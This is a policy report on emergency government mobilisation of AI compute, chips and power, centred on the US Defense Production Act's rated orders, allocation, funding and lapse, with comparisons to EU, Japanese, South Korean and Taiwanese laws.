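# Emergency government mobilisation of compute, chips and energy for AI

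## What would a government mobilise, and in what kind of emergency?

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. In an emergency mobilisation, a government decides who gets compute, the chips that supply it and the electricity that powers those chips. Companies normally buy and rent compute at market prices. A government might step in when it needs more compute than the market would deliver, or needs it sooner, as governments have done with steel and rubber in wartime.

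The best-known legal instrument is the US Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance private production for national defence. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Baker (2021) observes that the law's drafters were thinking of steel and tanks. Congress has since extended it to critical infrastructure and technologies, and Baker concludes that it applies to AI. Compute is harder to mobilise than steel, though, because a handful of private companies own most of it and nearly all the chips come from abroad.

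### One accelerator, from design to electricity

A government would mobilise accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and they provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI hardware. Google and Amazon account for much of the rest.

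Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC makes almost all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Baker points out that a Dutch company is the only maker of those.

The processor cannot work without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside it. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the factory step that joins processor and memory into one accelerator, and this work happens mostly in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms with plants in several countries, then build the accelerator into a server with its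 network links, power supply and cooling.

The server goes to a data centre, most likely owned by a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with the largest fleets of data centres. The last input is electricity, and the local utility and the grid operator decide how much the site can draw and when. Some owners want to avoid that dependence. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) reports in its series *Compute in America* that companies increasingly consider generating power on site because grid connections take so long.

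American law applies to chip designers, data centres and the power supply, but not to most of the factories that make the hardware. This affects nearly everything Washington could do quickly.

### Training, inference and a common unit

Companies use accelerators for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal parameters. Thousands of accelerators share one calculation for weeks or months and constantly exchange results. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which a few accelerators answer one request and then move on to the next. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

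A government can ration both kinds of work in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on 25,000 GPUs, a figure that IFP cites. A run of that size uses 600,000 accelerator-hours a day, which an official could instead give to a hospital network's chatbot or a vaccine laboratory.

The unit has flaws. Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so Epoch converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to inference performance, which also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's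 *AI chips* gives a November 2026 estimate that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. A ration fixed in H100-equivalents would therefore misjudge what newer chips can do for such work. Location also matters, because a large training run needs its accelerators together on one fast network, and a million spare hours scattered over a hundred sites could not support one.

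### The stock, the flow and three time scales

Planners need to distinguish the stock of machines already running from the flow of new chips and power supply still on the way.

By the end of 2025 the big chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were running, assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* does. Epoch's June 2026 analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put global capacity at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026, about what that lag would predict. The present total is surely much higher. Epoch estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative sales grew at the same rate, they would have neared 40 million by the end of September 2026, though this figure is an extrapolation, not a count.

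Growth this fast makes new chip deliveries unusually important. If growth holds steady at 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter's chips make up about a fifth of all chips ever sold, and the latest year's about 60%. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPU alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A government that claimed a few months of deliveries would hold a great deal of compute, and one that lost a year of deliveries would miss out on more compute than it had at the start.

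Within days, a government could mobilise only the computers that are already installed. They have power, and reassigning them to new users requires contracts, software and security clearance.

Over months, a government can also redirect chips that are already in production or in warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that hardware takes weeks or months after delivery to become a working cluster. Vendors often record a sale when the server assembler receives the chip, so the delay between a recorded sale and a working cluster can be longer.

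New factories, data centres and power plants take years to build. Gigawatt-scale data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest sites at under two years from empty land to operation. A new transmission line in the United States takes ten years on average, according to IFP.

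### Who holds the compute, and how much power it draws

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents. This concentration would make mobilisation easier to administer, because a government could reach most of the stock through five companies. It also gives those companies a strong bargaining position.

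Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and others. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 1, a site that held 200,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million), but they total about 6 million, less than a third of the chips sold by then. An order that named only these developers would therefore miss most of the compute, much of which serves cloud customers and products such as advertising and search.

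The location of compute determines which government can give orders on the spot. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries, and American companies may own a good part of it.

Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, Epoch AI estimates, which is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. Epoch added up the rated power of every chip and multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and networks. Elsewhere it puts the multiplier at roughly two, which would lower the total to 24 GW. Actual consumption is lower still, because data centres have idle time and maintenance. The 99 large sites in Epoch's database have 20.4 GW of capacity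 in total, and their average use is typically 60–80% of that. The 30 GW estimate is best read as a ceiling for the end of 2025, and chips sold since then will have raised it.

### Four tools

Priority moves a government order to the front of the queue. In the American system, the order carries a rating, and the supplier must fill it before unrated ones. The government still pays for what it orders. The Defense Department alone uses the Defense Production Act's priority and allocation powers over 300,000 times a year, according to Baker, who suggests that the government could claim priority in cloud computing the same way.

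In an allocation, the government decides how much of a scarce supply each user receives. A priority order leaves the supplier to decide how to serve its other customers, whereas an allocation also sets shares for private users, so the government has to know the total supply and the competing needs. The DPA sets a higher bar for allocation across the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. Baker would keep this power for an emergency such as armed conflict, or a rival's AI breakthrough that gave it a decisive security advantage.

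In a requisition, the state compulsorily takes property, or the use of it, and compensates the owner. A state could requisition a warehouse of accelerators or the running of a whole data centre. It would have the hardware but not necessarily the engineers, software or models needed to use it, which is probably why requisition gets less attention in this field than it did for ships and lorries.

In paid expansion, the government funds capacity that companies would not otherwise build in time. The DPA provides for loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies, and Baker gives the example of guaranteeing purchases of lithography machines to start an American industry that makes them. Only paid expansion adds to the total supply. Priority, allocation and requisition move existing supply from one user to another, so they are quick but leave someone worse off each time.

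### Four emergencies

A war that cut off Taiwan would reduce the supply of new AI chips. IBM's *What is an AI chip?* mentions that some analysts have speculated that a Chinese invasion might shut down TSMC's production of them altogether. The accelerators already in American data centres would keep running for several years, though how long AI hardware lasts is disputed. But the yearly additions that make up most of the world's compute would shrink to what other factories could supply, just as military and intelligence demand rose. Allocation fits this case best, because the shortage would be general and long. Paying to expand chip factories elsewhere would also be urgent, but it would add no chips for the first few years.

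A pandemic would call for a modest amount of compute very soon. Researchers would want accelerators to predict protein structures, screen candidate drugs and model the spread of the disease. A generous programme of 50,000 accelerators for 90 days would use 108 million accelerator-hours, which the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could supply in about seven hours. So a priority order or a voluntary offer from one cloud company would be enough. Other supplies are likely to run short first. In 2020 the Trump administration used the DPA eighteen times to channel raw materials into vaccines and therapeutics, Baker writes, while hospitals were short of masks and gowns.

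A large cyberattack would create a need for inference within hours, as defenders used AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in the software of hospitals, banks and power companies. The strongest models belong to a few developers, and the open-weight models that anyone can download trail them in cyber capability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A government that took over accelerators without a leading developer's cooperation would have to rely on these weaker models. Computing capacity might also be scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* judges that a shortage is likely to be near if trends continue, above all for the long-context work that drives AI agents, which defenders would be running.

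When a heat wave or a gas shortage leaves too little electricity, data centres are a problem for the grid operator, and the useful instruction is curtailment, an order to a large user to cut its consumption for a time. High prices alone would not be enough. IFP puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the electricity at about 5% of that. On those figures, an owner who was just breaking even would keep the machines on until power cost roughly twenty times as much.

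The four cases can also overlap. An attack on the grid during a war over Taiwan would leave a data centre with both a rated order to fill and an instruction to switch off. Someone would then have to decide which work to stop first. Operators can usually save a training run part-way and resume it later, so training would be the natural choice unless the run was itself the government's priority.

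## What powers does the US government have to put its own orders first?

The Defense Production Act provides three of the four tools: priority and allocation in Title I, and paid expansion in Title III. Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and the rules that let competitors cooperate. Congress let four of the original 1950 Act's seven titles lapse by the middle of 1953, including Title II, which gave the government the power to requisition property. As a result, officials can use the present Act to make a cloud company serve the government first, but not to take its machines.

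All three titles serve "national defense", which the Act defines broadly. The term covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A war over Taiwan, a cyberattack on banks and a shortage of electricity all fit this definition easily. A pandemic fits less directly, although the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act to respond to COVID-19.

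Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides the Title I powers among departments. The Energy Department handles electricity and fuel, and the Department of Health and Human Services handles medical supplies. The Commerce Department handles whatever the other departments do not, including chips and servers, and very probably rented compute.

### A rated order, step by step

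If the Defense Department wanted to rent 10,000 accelerators from a cloud company for 30 days, a contracting officer could place the order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a Commerce Department regulation (15 CFR Part 700). The defence secretary must first have determined in writing that the programme the order supports is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The order needs no declaration of war or emergency.

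A valid rated order must include a priority rating, a specific delivery date, the signature of an authorised person and a statement that the order is certified for national defence use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The rating is a two-letter rank followed by a programme code. For example, DO-A7 marks an order of ordinary priority for military electronics and communications equipment.

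Rated orders have two ranks, DO and DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The Defense Department uses DX only for the few programmes that its secretary or deputy secretary has designated as the most urgent in the country. When two orders of the same rank conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date.

The cloud company must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days, and a DX order within 10. Those deadlines would be too long in a cyberattack, but for emergency preparedness orders the regulation lets an official demand an answer in as little as six hours if the disaster has already happened, or twelve hours if it is imminent.

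A company must normally accept a rated order. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated work, or impose harsher terms. It must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, but it then has to offer the earliest date it can. Existing unrated orders do not justify rejecting a date. The company must also reject a date that would delay rated orders of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted.

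The regulation also lets a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. It may refuse a private contractor that makes the same item, but it may not refuse the government on that ground. It may also refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold to anyone in the past two years.

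A cloud company that rents out accelerators every day could not rely on the own-use exception. A company that has used its accelerators only for its own products might have a good argument that the exception applies. A company that had rented out some of its capacity would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it had sold in the past two years, whichever was larger. The regulation's drafters had factories in mind, so applying this test to a data centre would probably cause a dispute. Lawyers also disagree about whether the government could use the Act to make an AI company change its product.

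Once the company has accepted the order, it must schedule its work to meet the date. If it has no spare machines, it must move customers with unrated orders off theirs, even in the middle of a job. In the example, that could mean interrupting a start-up's training run. Title I does not apply to employment contracts, so the company's engineers can still resign.

The rating then passes down the supply chain. If the company needs extra network switches to fill the order, it must order them under the same rating, and the switch maker must do the same with its own suppliers. The regulation waives this requirement for small purchases that will arrive on time anyway. The legal duty stops at the US border. Abroad, the Commerce Department has to rely on suppliers' goodwill or on arrangements with their governments.

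A buyer who has trouble getting an order filled can ask the Commerce Department for what the regulation calls special priorities assistance. The department may persuade the supplier, or it may issue a directive, which normally outranks even DX orders. In an urgent shortage, a directive to one of the five largest owners of compute would probably achieve more than many ordinary ratings.

### Penalties and displaced customers

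Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime under the Act, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a hyperscaler, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Military orders can also rest on the Selective Service Act, which raises the maximum to a $50,000 fine and three years in prison.

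Customers who lose their place in the queue also have claims in theory. But Section 707 of the Act protects a supplier from damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid.

The leading case is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern sued over airliners that arrived late because McDonnell Douglas had put military work first during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas argued that officials had informally pressed it to put military orders first, often without formal ratings. A federal appeals court accepted that such pressure, like a formal rating, could excuse the delay, and reversed the verdict.

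In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives a supplier immunity but does not oblige the government to reimburse its losses. Makers of the herbicide Agent Orange had wanted the government to cover the cost of settling with veterans. A cloud company could therefore use section 707 to defeat a displaced customer's lawsuit, but not to recover from the government the revenue it lost from that customer.

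### Controlling the civilian market

The allocation power in Title I covers materials, services and facilities, and Commerce Department rules set out three ways to use it. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires a company to take or stop a particular action. An allotment limits the quantity that may go to a particular use.

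Officials could easily apply all three to accelerator-hours. They could tell each large cloud company to reserve 10% of its accelerators, or cap the hours available for training advertising models. The department's stated policy is to allocate only when priorities cannot meet defence needs, or when using them would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. The policy also rules out rationing at the retail level, so the department could divide compute among companies but not ration individual subscribers' use of chatbots.

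The Act requires the president to make two strictly worded findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material "is a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". The second is that defence needs "cannot otherwise be met without creating a significant dislocation of the normal distribution" of it to civilians, "to such a degree as to create appreciable hardship".

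Section 101(b) of the Act requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The Defense Department's daily use of rated orders makes sense only if the narrower reading is right.

In most emergencies where compute might run short, the government would struggle to make the findings honestly, because market-wide hardship is difficult to show when a few companies have spare machines and will rent them out. A long cut-off of Taiwanese chips would be the exception.

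Title I also bans hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stockpile it to resell above the prevailing price. The Trump administration used this ban against dealers in medical masks in 2020, and a future president could designate accelerators in the same way. A hyperscaler would argue that it reasonably needs every chip it buys, and the government would find that hard to disprove.

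### Title III: paying for more

Title III authorises loan guarantees under section 301, loans under section 302, and purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies under section 303. Presidents have used section 303 most visibly in recent years.

Before the government can use section 303, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to national defence, that industry will not provide it in time without help, and that this is the most practical form of help. The government must also notify Congress of the shortfall, and spending above $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress.

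Presidents often waive these requirements. The Act permits a waiver during a national emergency, or when a shortfall would severely impair national defence. President Biden used it in February 2023, and President Trump used it in a series of energy determinations in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. An October 2026 determination on petroleum production, refining and logistics also waived the requirements, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

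Funding is a firmer limit. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next. IFP puts the capital cost of a data centre at $45,000 per H100, so $750 million would pay for about 17,000 H100s, a tiny fraction of the accelerators in private hands. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, with critical chemicals, strategic materials and munitions among the largest items.

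A president can have wide discretion over Defense Production Act money, as the most recent funding shows. In July 2025 Congress appropriated $1 billion without specifying its purpose. Republicans did this to comply with budget rules but had fossil fuels in mind, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department has since set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. Another $42 million went to a gas pipeline into New York, and some went to grid equipment. Roll Call found that officials announced several awards alongside Republican politicians in competitive races weeks before the midterm elections.

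Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties, starting long before this administration, have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The awards since 2025 support that argument. But the same flexibility would let a president move quickly on chips or data centres, since determining that they are essential would make any remaining money available.

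Title III money can go only to "domestic sources", meaning businesses in the United States or Canada and, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom. It could fund a chip factory in Arizona but not one in Taiwan.

It is also unclear how far the government may go in taking ownership stakes in companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and the company cited section 303 as the authority. The Congressional Research Service notes that section 303 does not explicitly authorise the government to buy shares.

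### Title VII: agreements and information

Companies could sometimes solve a shortage by working together, but antitrust law discourages them from trying. Section 708, in Title VII, addresses this by allowing voluntary agreements. The president or a delegated official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness for it. Officials then draft an agreement with the companies, and the attorney general must certify that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims.

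President Trump started this process for munitions with a memorandum dated 11 June 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the preparation took nine months. Michael Cadenazzi, the defence official responsible for industrial policy, said he had been working on it since around September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. After the memorandum, the companies still had to negotiate an agreement.

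Voluntary agreements are probably the part of the Defense Production Act that best suits compute, and the part that most needs preparation. An agreement could settle in advance which cloud company would take on hospital systems, which would take on vaccine research, and how each would move its ordinary customers. Shipping lines already have a similar agreement to carry military cargo. An agreement that companies began drafting after a cyberattack would come far too late to help.

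Officials also need to know what is available. Section 705 lets the president demand information from any person as necessary to administer the Act. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require companies to report large training runs and the location and total power of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the section remains, so another president could reinstate the reporting requirement without a new law. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, and the government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

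### What can the government still seize?

The 1953 lapse left the president without a general power to requisition industrial property. This mattered because the Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, as he had done in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The vote was six to three. The justices noted that two statutes did allow seizure under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. These were Title II of the Defense Production Act and section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which survives as section 3816 of Title 50 of the US Code.

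Section 3816 lets the president place orders with anyone who operates a plant, mine or other facility capable of producing articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. If the operator refuses to give the order precedence, misses the deadline, delivers the wrong goods, or will not supply at a fair price, the president may take possession of the facility and run it. The government must then pay fair compensation.

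The government can use this power on a chip or server factory on American soil, but its use on a data centre is doubtful. Rented compute is a service, and a court might not accept that a data centre produces "articles or materials". The government also can't use the power for a pandemic response or to defend civilian hospitals against hackers, because it covers only military goods. The section has no expiry date, which makes it more useful as a reserve power than its narrow scope suggests.

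Other US laws also allow seizure. Title 10, which governs the armed forces, contains a similar power over plants that can make arms or necessary military supplies, but only in war or when war is imminent. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president use or control wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to transmission, so a government lawyer could argue that section 706 covers a data centre. No court has decided the point, and a judge might well think that training an AI model has little to do with sending messages.

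The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government confiscate property, but only after an attack on the United States or during armed hostilities, and only if the property belongs to foreign people, organisations or countries involved. The government might be able to use it to seize an enemy-owned data centre in Virginia, but not one owned by Amazon. The government can also condemn land and buildings that it has authority to acquire, if it pays just compensation, but condemning a data centre would not necessarily give it the servers inside.

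Federal law still explicitly allows the government to requisition American ships in a national emergency, but Congress has passed no equivalent for computers. An administration that wanted to take over a hyperscaler's machines would have to read one of these laws very broadly, and courts may strike down a seizure that no statute clearly authorises, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown*.

### Expiry and lapse

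Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorised its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, the Congressional Research Service reports, sometimes for five years and sometimes for a few months. In the past 40 years it has let them lapse at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The 2025 lapse coincided with a government shutdown and ended when Congress extended the Act to January 2026. Congress later extended it again, to 30 September 2026.

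The Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a stopgap spending law, is now in force. Section 2004 moves the expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate passed the law on 8 August and the House passed it on 1 September, by 370 votes to 48, according to Military Times' *House passes funding bill to avert government shutdown* (2026). President Trump signed it the next day, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The October determination on petroleum therefore came before the Act's new expiry date.

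Congress had not extended the Defense Production Act again by 3 December 2026. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that day that government funding would run out on 11 December unless Congress passed another law. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported on 1 December that negotiations were stuck over money for the war with Iran. The White House has suggested a stopgap funding bill that could run to 31 March 2027, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Another short extension of the Act would most naturally be part of that bill, as it was in September, but only if Congress includes it.

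If the Act lapses again, the government would lose the power to place new rated orders under Title I and make new commitments under Title III. Money already appropriated would remain in the fund, but officials could not commit it to new Title III projects. Some parts of the Act have no expiry date, including the immunity in section 707 and the voluntary agreements in section 708. Existing contracts under the Act would also continue.

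The armed forces would also have a fallback. During the lapse of 1990–91, days before the Gulf War began, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which kept priority ratings going for military orders under the Selective Service Act and other defence statutes. Civilian agencies had no such substitute, so a lapse would do the most harm in emergencies where the military was not the customer, such as a pandemic.

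### H.R. 7688

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would end the run of short extensions by renewing the DPA until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026. As of mid-August, it had no companion bill in the Senate. A new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, meets on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

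The most important change for compute would limit when the president can use Title I. At present, the president needs only to judge an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the change, the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency that the president had declared, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster law), or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary.

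The new test would probably restrain presidents less than it appears to. They can declare a national emergency with a signature, and dozens are usually in force at once, mostly to support economic sanctions. A president would declare one within hours of a war over Taiwan or a crippling cyberattack. The test would matter more before an emergency, when the Defense Department routinely places rated orders. Officials who wanted to reserve compute for a future crisis would have to tie the order to an existing emergency or wait.

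The bill would loosen some spending limits and tighten others. It would raise the amount the fund may carry over from $750 million to $2 billion. Under section 303, it would raise the threshold for notifying Congress to $100 million, and spending above that threshold would no longer require an act of Congress. But the bill would also abolish the emergency waivers that presidents have used freely, limit each subsidy to one year with short renewals, and bar the government from buying shares that would give it 15% or more of a company.

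The bill would also allow grants and purchases in NATO countries and major non-NATO allies such as South Korea, but only for critical minerals and materials. South Korean memory chips would remain outside Title III.

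## What powers do other governments have over chips and compute?

A US contracting officer can place a rated order in peacetime, and the supplier has to fill it. Few other governments have a similar power. Their strongest powers usually begin only when politicians formally declare an emergency, which they rarely do. Most of the laws also concern goods and factories, so they apply more easily to chip makers than to companies that rent out compute.

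| Law | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Chips Act (2023) | A vote of national ministers | Chip plants with a special EU status or subsidies that carry the duty | A simulation exercise |
| Japan: Economic Security Promotion Act (2022) | The cabinet lists a product as critical | Companies that apply for support | Subsidies for chips and AI computing |
| South Korea: Price Stabilisation Act | A shortage that threatens the economy | Makers and sellers of the scarce product | Masks in 2020, urea solution in 2021 |
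| Taiwan: All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act (2001) | A presidential emergency order | People and companies in Taiwan | Surveys and exercises |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Emergency regulations | Anyone in the UK | None in its first 20 years |
| China: National Defence Mobilization Law (2010) | A decision of the national legislature's Standing Committee | All organisations and individuals | No public mobilisation order |
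| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act (1952) | One minister's judgement | Whoever holds the goods | Once, in 2025 |

### The EU's crisis stage

The European Union's Chips Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, intervene in the chip market during a "crisis stage". This stage requires a serious disruption that causes significant shortages of chips or the materials for them. The shortages must also prevent the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors, badly enough to harm society, the economy and security.

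The Commission first assesses the evidence and consults a board of member-state representatives. It can then propose the crisis stage to the Council, where national ministers decide by qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 countries representing 65% of the population. The crisis stage can initially last up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

*When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the Act does not define terms such as "significant shortages", which gives the Commission wide latitude. It says the loss of the dominant maker of leading-edge chips would arguably meet both conditions. A war over Taiwan would therefore probably qualify, but ministers would still have to vote before the Commission could issue any orders.

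Once the crisis stage begins, the Commission can demand information from companies along the supply chain about their capacity and disruptions. It can also buy chips centrally if two or more member states ask it to, much as it bought COVID-19 vaccines.

The third tool, the priority-rated order, resembles an American rated order, but the Commission issues it, and only as a last resort. The Commission sets the deadline and, where relevant, the product and quantity, and the price must be fair and reasonable. Only critical sectors and their suppliers can benefit, and only if they have already tried to protect themselves from the shortage. The Commission must hear from the manufacturer first, and it may not issue an order that the plant cannot fill or that would put the business at serious risk.

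The order overrides the manufacturer's other contracts, and the manufacturer is not liable for any breaches needed to comply. Refusal can cost up to 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day. A company that takes in €10 million a day would pay up to €150,000 for each working day, so a long refusal would cost far more than the Defense Production Act's maximum fine.

However, the order binds very few companies. It applies to "integrated production facilities" and "open EU foundries", which are plants granted a special status for bringing new chip-making to Europe, and to companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. Any other manufacturer can refuse.

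The Act also requires a chip company in the EU to tell the Commission if it receives another country's priority order. If that order seriously affects critical sectors in Europe, the Commission may require the company to prioritise European orders too. A European supplier to an American defence contractor could then face competing American and European priority orders for the same production line.

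None of this would produce accelerators, because the EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission hopes for pilot production at a first leading-edge plant between 2030 and 2033. The order power covers chips, intermediate products and raw materials, but not rented compute. A European data centre could ask for priority because digital infrastructure counts as a critical sector, but the Commission could not use the Act to tell it whom to serve.

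The Council did not activate the crisis stage in autumn 2025, when car makers ran short of chips from the Dutch company Nexperia. The Commission held its first simulation of a chip shortage with member states that year, and it now admits that "significant gaps remain" in the EU's ability to handle a real one.

The European Commission's proposal of 3 June 2026, known as Chips Act 2.0, would replace the 2023 law. The definition of a crisis and the Council vote would stay the same, but the Commission could send priority-rated orders to more of the supply chain, including packaging plants and makers of materials and equipment. It could also demand information earlier, after an alert but before a crisis is declared, with fines of up to €300,000 for false or incomplete answers. A new online platform would pool supply-chain data, and some recipients of the new EU status would have to join.

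A company could still avoid the duty to fill priority orders by forgoing both EU status and public money. The EU institutions aim to adopt the law by the second quarter of 2027, when the Commission also plans to publish a blueprint that assigns roles in a chip crisis.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Like Title III of the Defense Production Act, Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act works mainly by paying companies to expand supply. The cabinet lists critical products, and companies with approved plans to secure supplies of them can receive subsidies. The December 2022 list included chips and cloud programs. In April 2024 the economy ministry used the cloud category to offer five companies, including Sakura Internet and KDDI, up to ¥72.5 billion for AI computing.

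Japan's compulsory powers are in older laws. A law passed during the 1973 oil crisis lets the government ration goods that matter to daily life or the national economy when prices soar and supply fails. In March 2020 officials used it to ban the resale of masks at a profit and to instruct mask makers to sell to the state. They could probably apply it to chips, but the law covers goods, and rented compute is a service.

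South Korea has compelled manufacturers more often. In March 2020 it used the Price Stabilisation Act to require mask makers to sell 80% of their output through public channels. In November 2021 it controlled sales of urea solution, which diesel lorries need, after China restricted exports. A 2022 law on strategic industries similarly lets the government adjust the production, delivery and export of products such as chips for up to six months when a disruption threatens the economy.

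In wartime or a comparable emergency, the Requisition Act of 1963 also lets the South Korean armed forces take goods, facilities and rights they need for military operations. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so using either law could reduce the supply of accelerators worldwide.

Taiwan's mobilisation law has two phases. In peacetime, ministries survey factories, materials and skilled workers and plan how they would use them, and companies must cooperate. Compulsory mobilisation begins when the president issues an emergency order in war, imminent war or another grave emergency. The cabinet must approve the order, and the legislature must ratify it within ten days or it lapses.

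President Lee Teng-hui issued Taiwan's last such order after the September 1999 earthquake, before the present mobilisation law existed. It let officials requisition empty land and buildings, rescue equipment, vehicles, ships and aircraft. In January 2020 the government requisitioned the output of the island's mask factories under a disease-control law, which shows that officials can take over a whole industry's production quickly without a presidential order.

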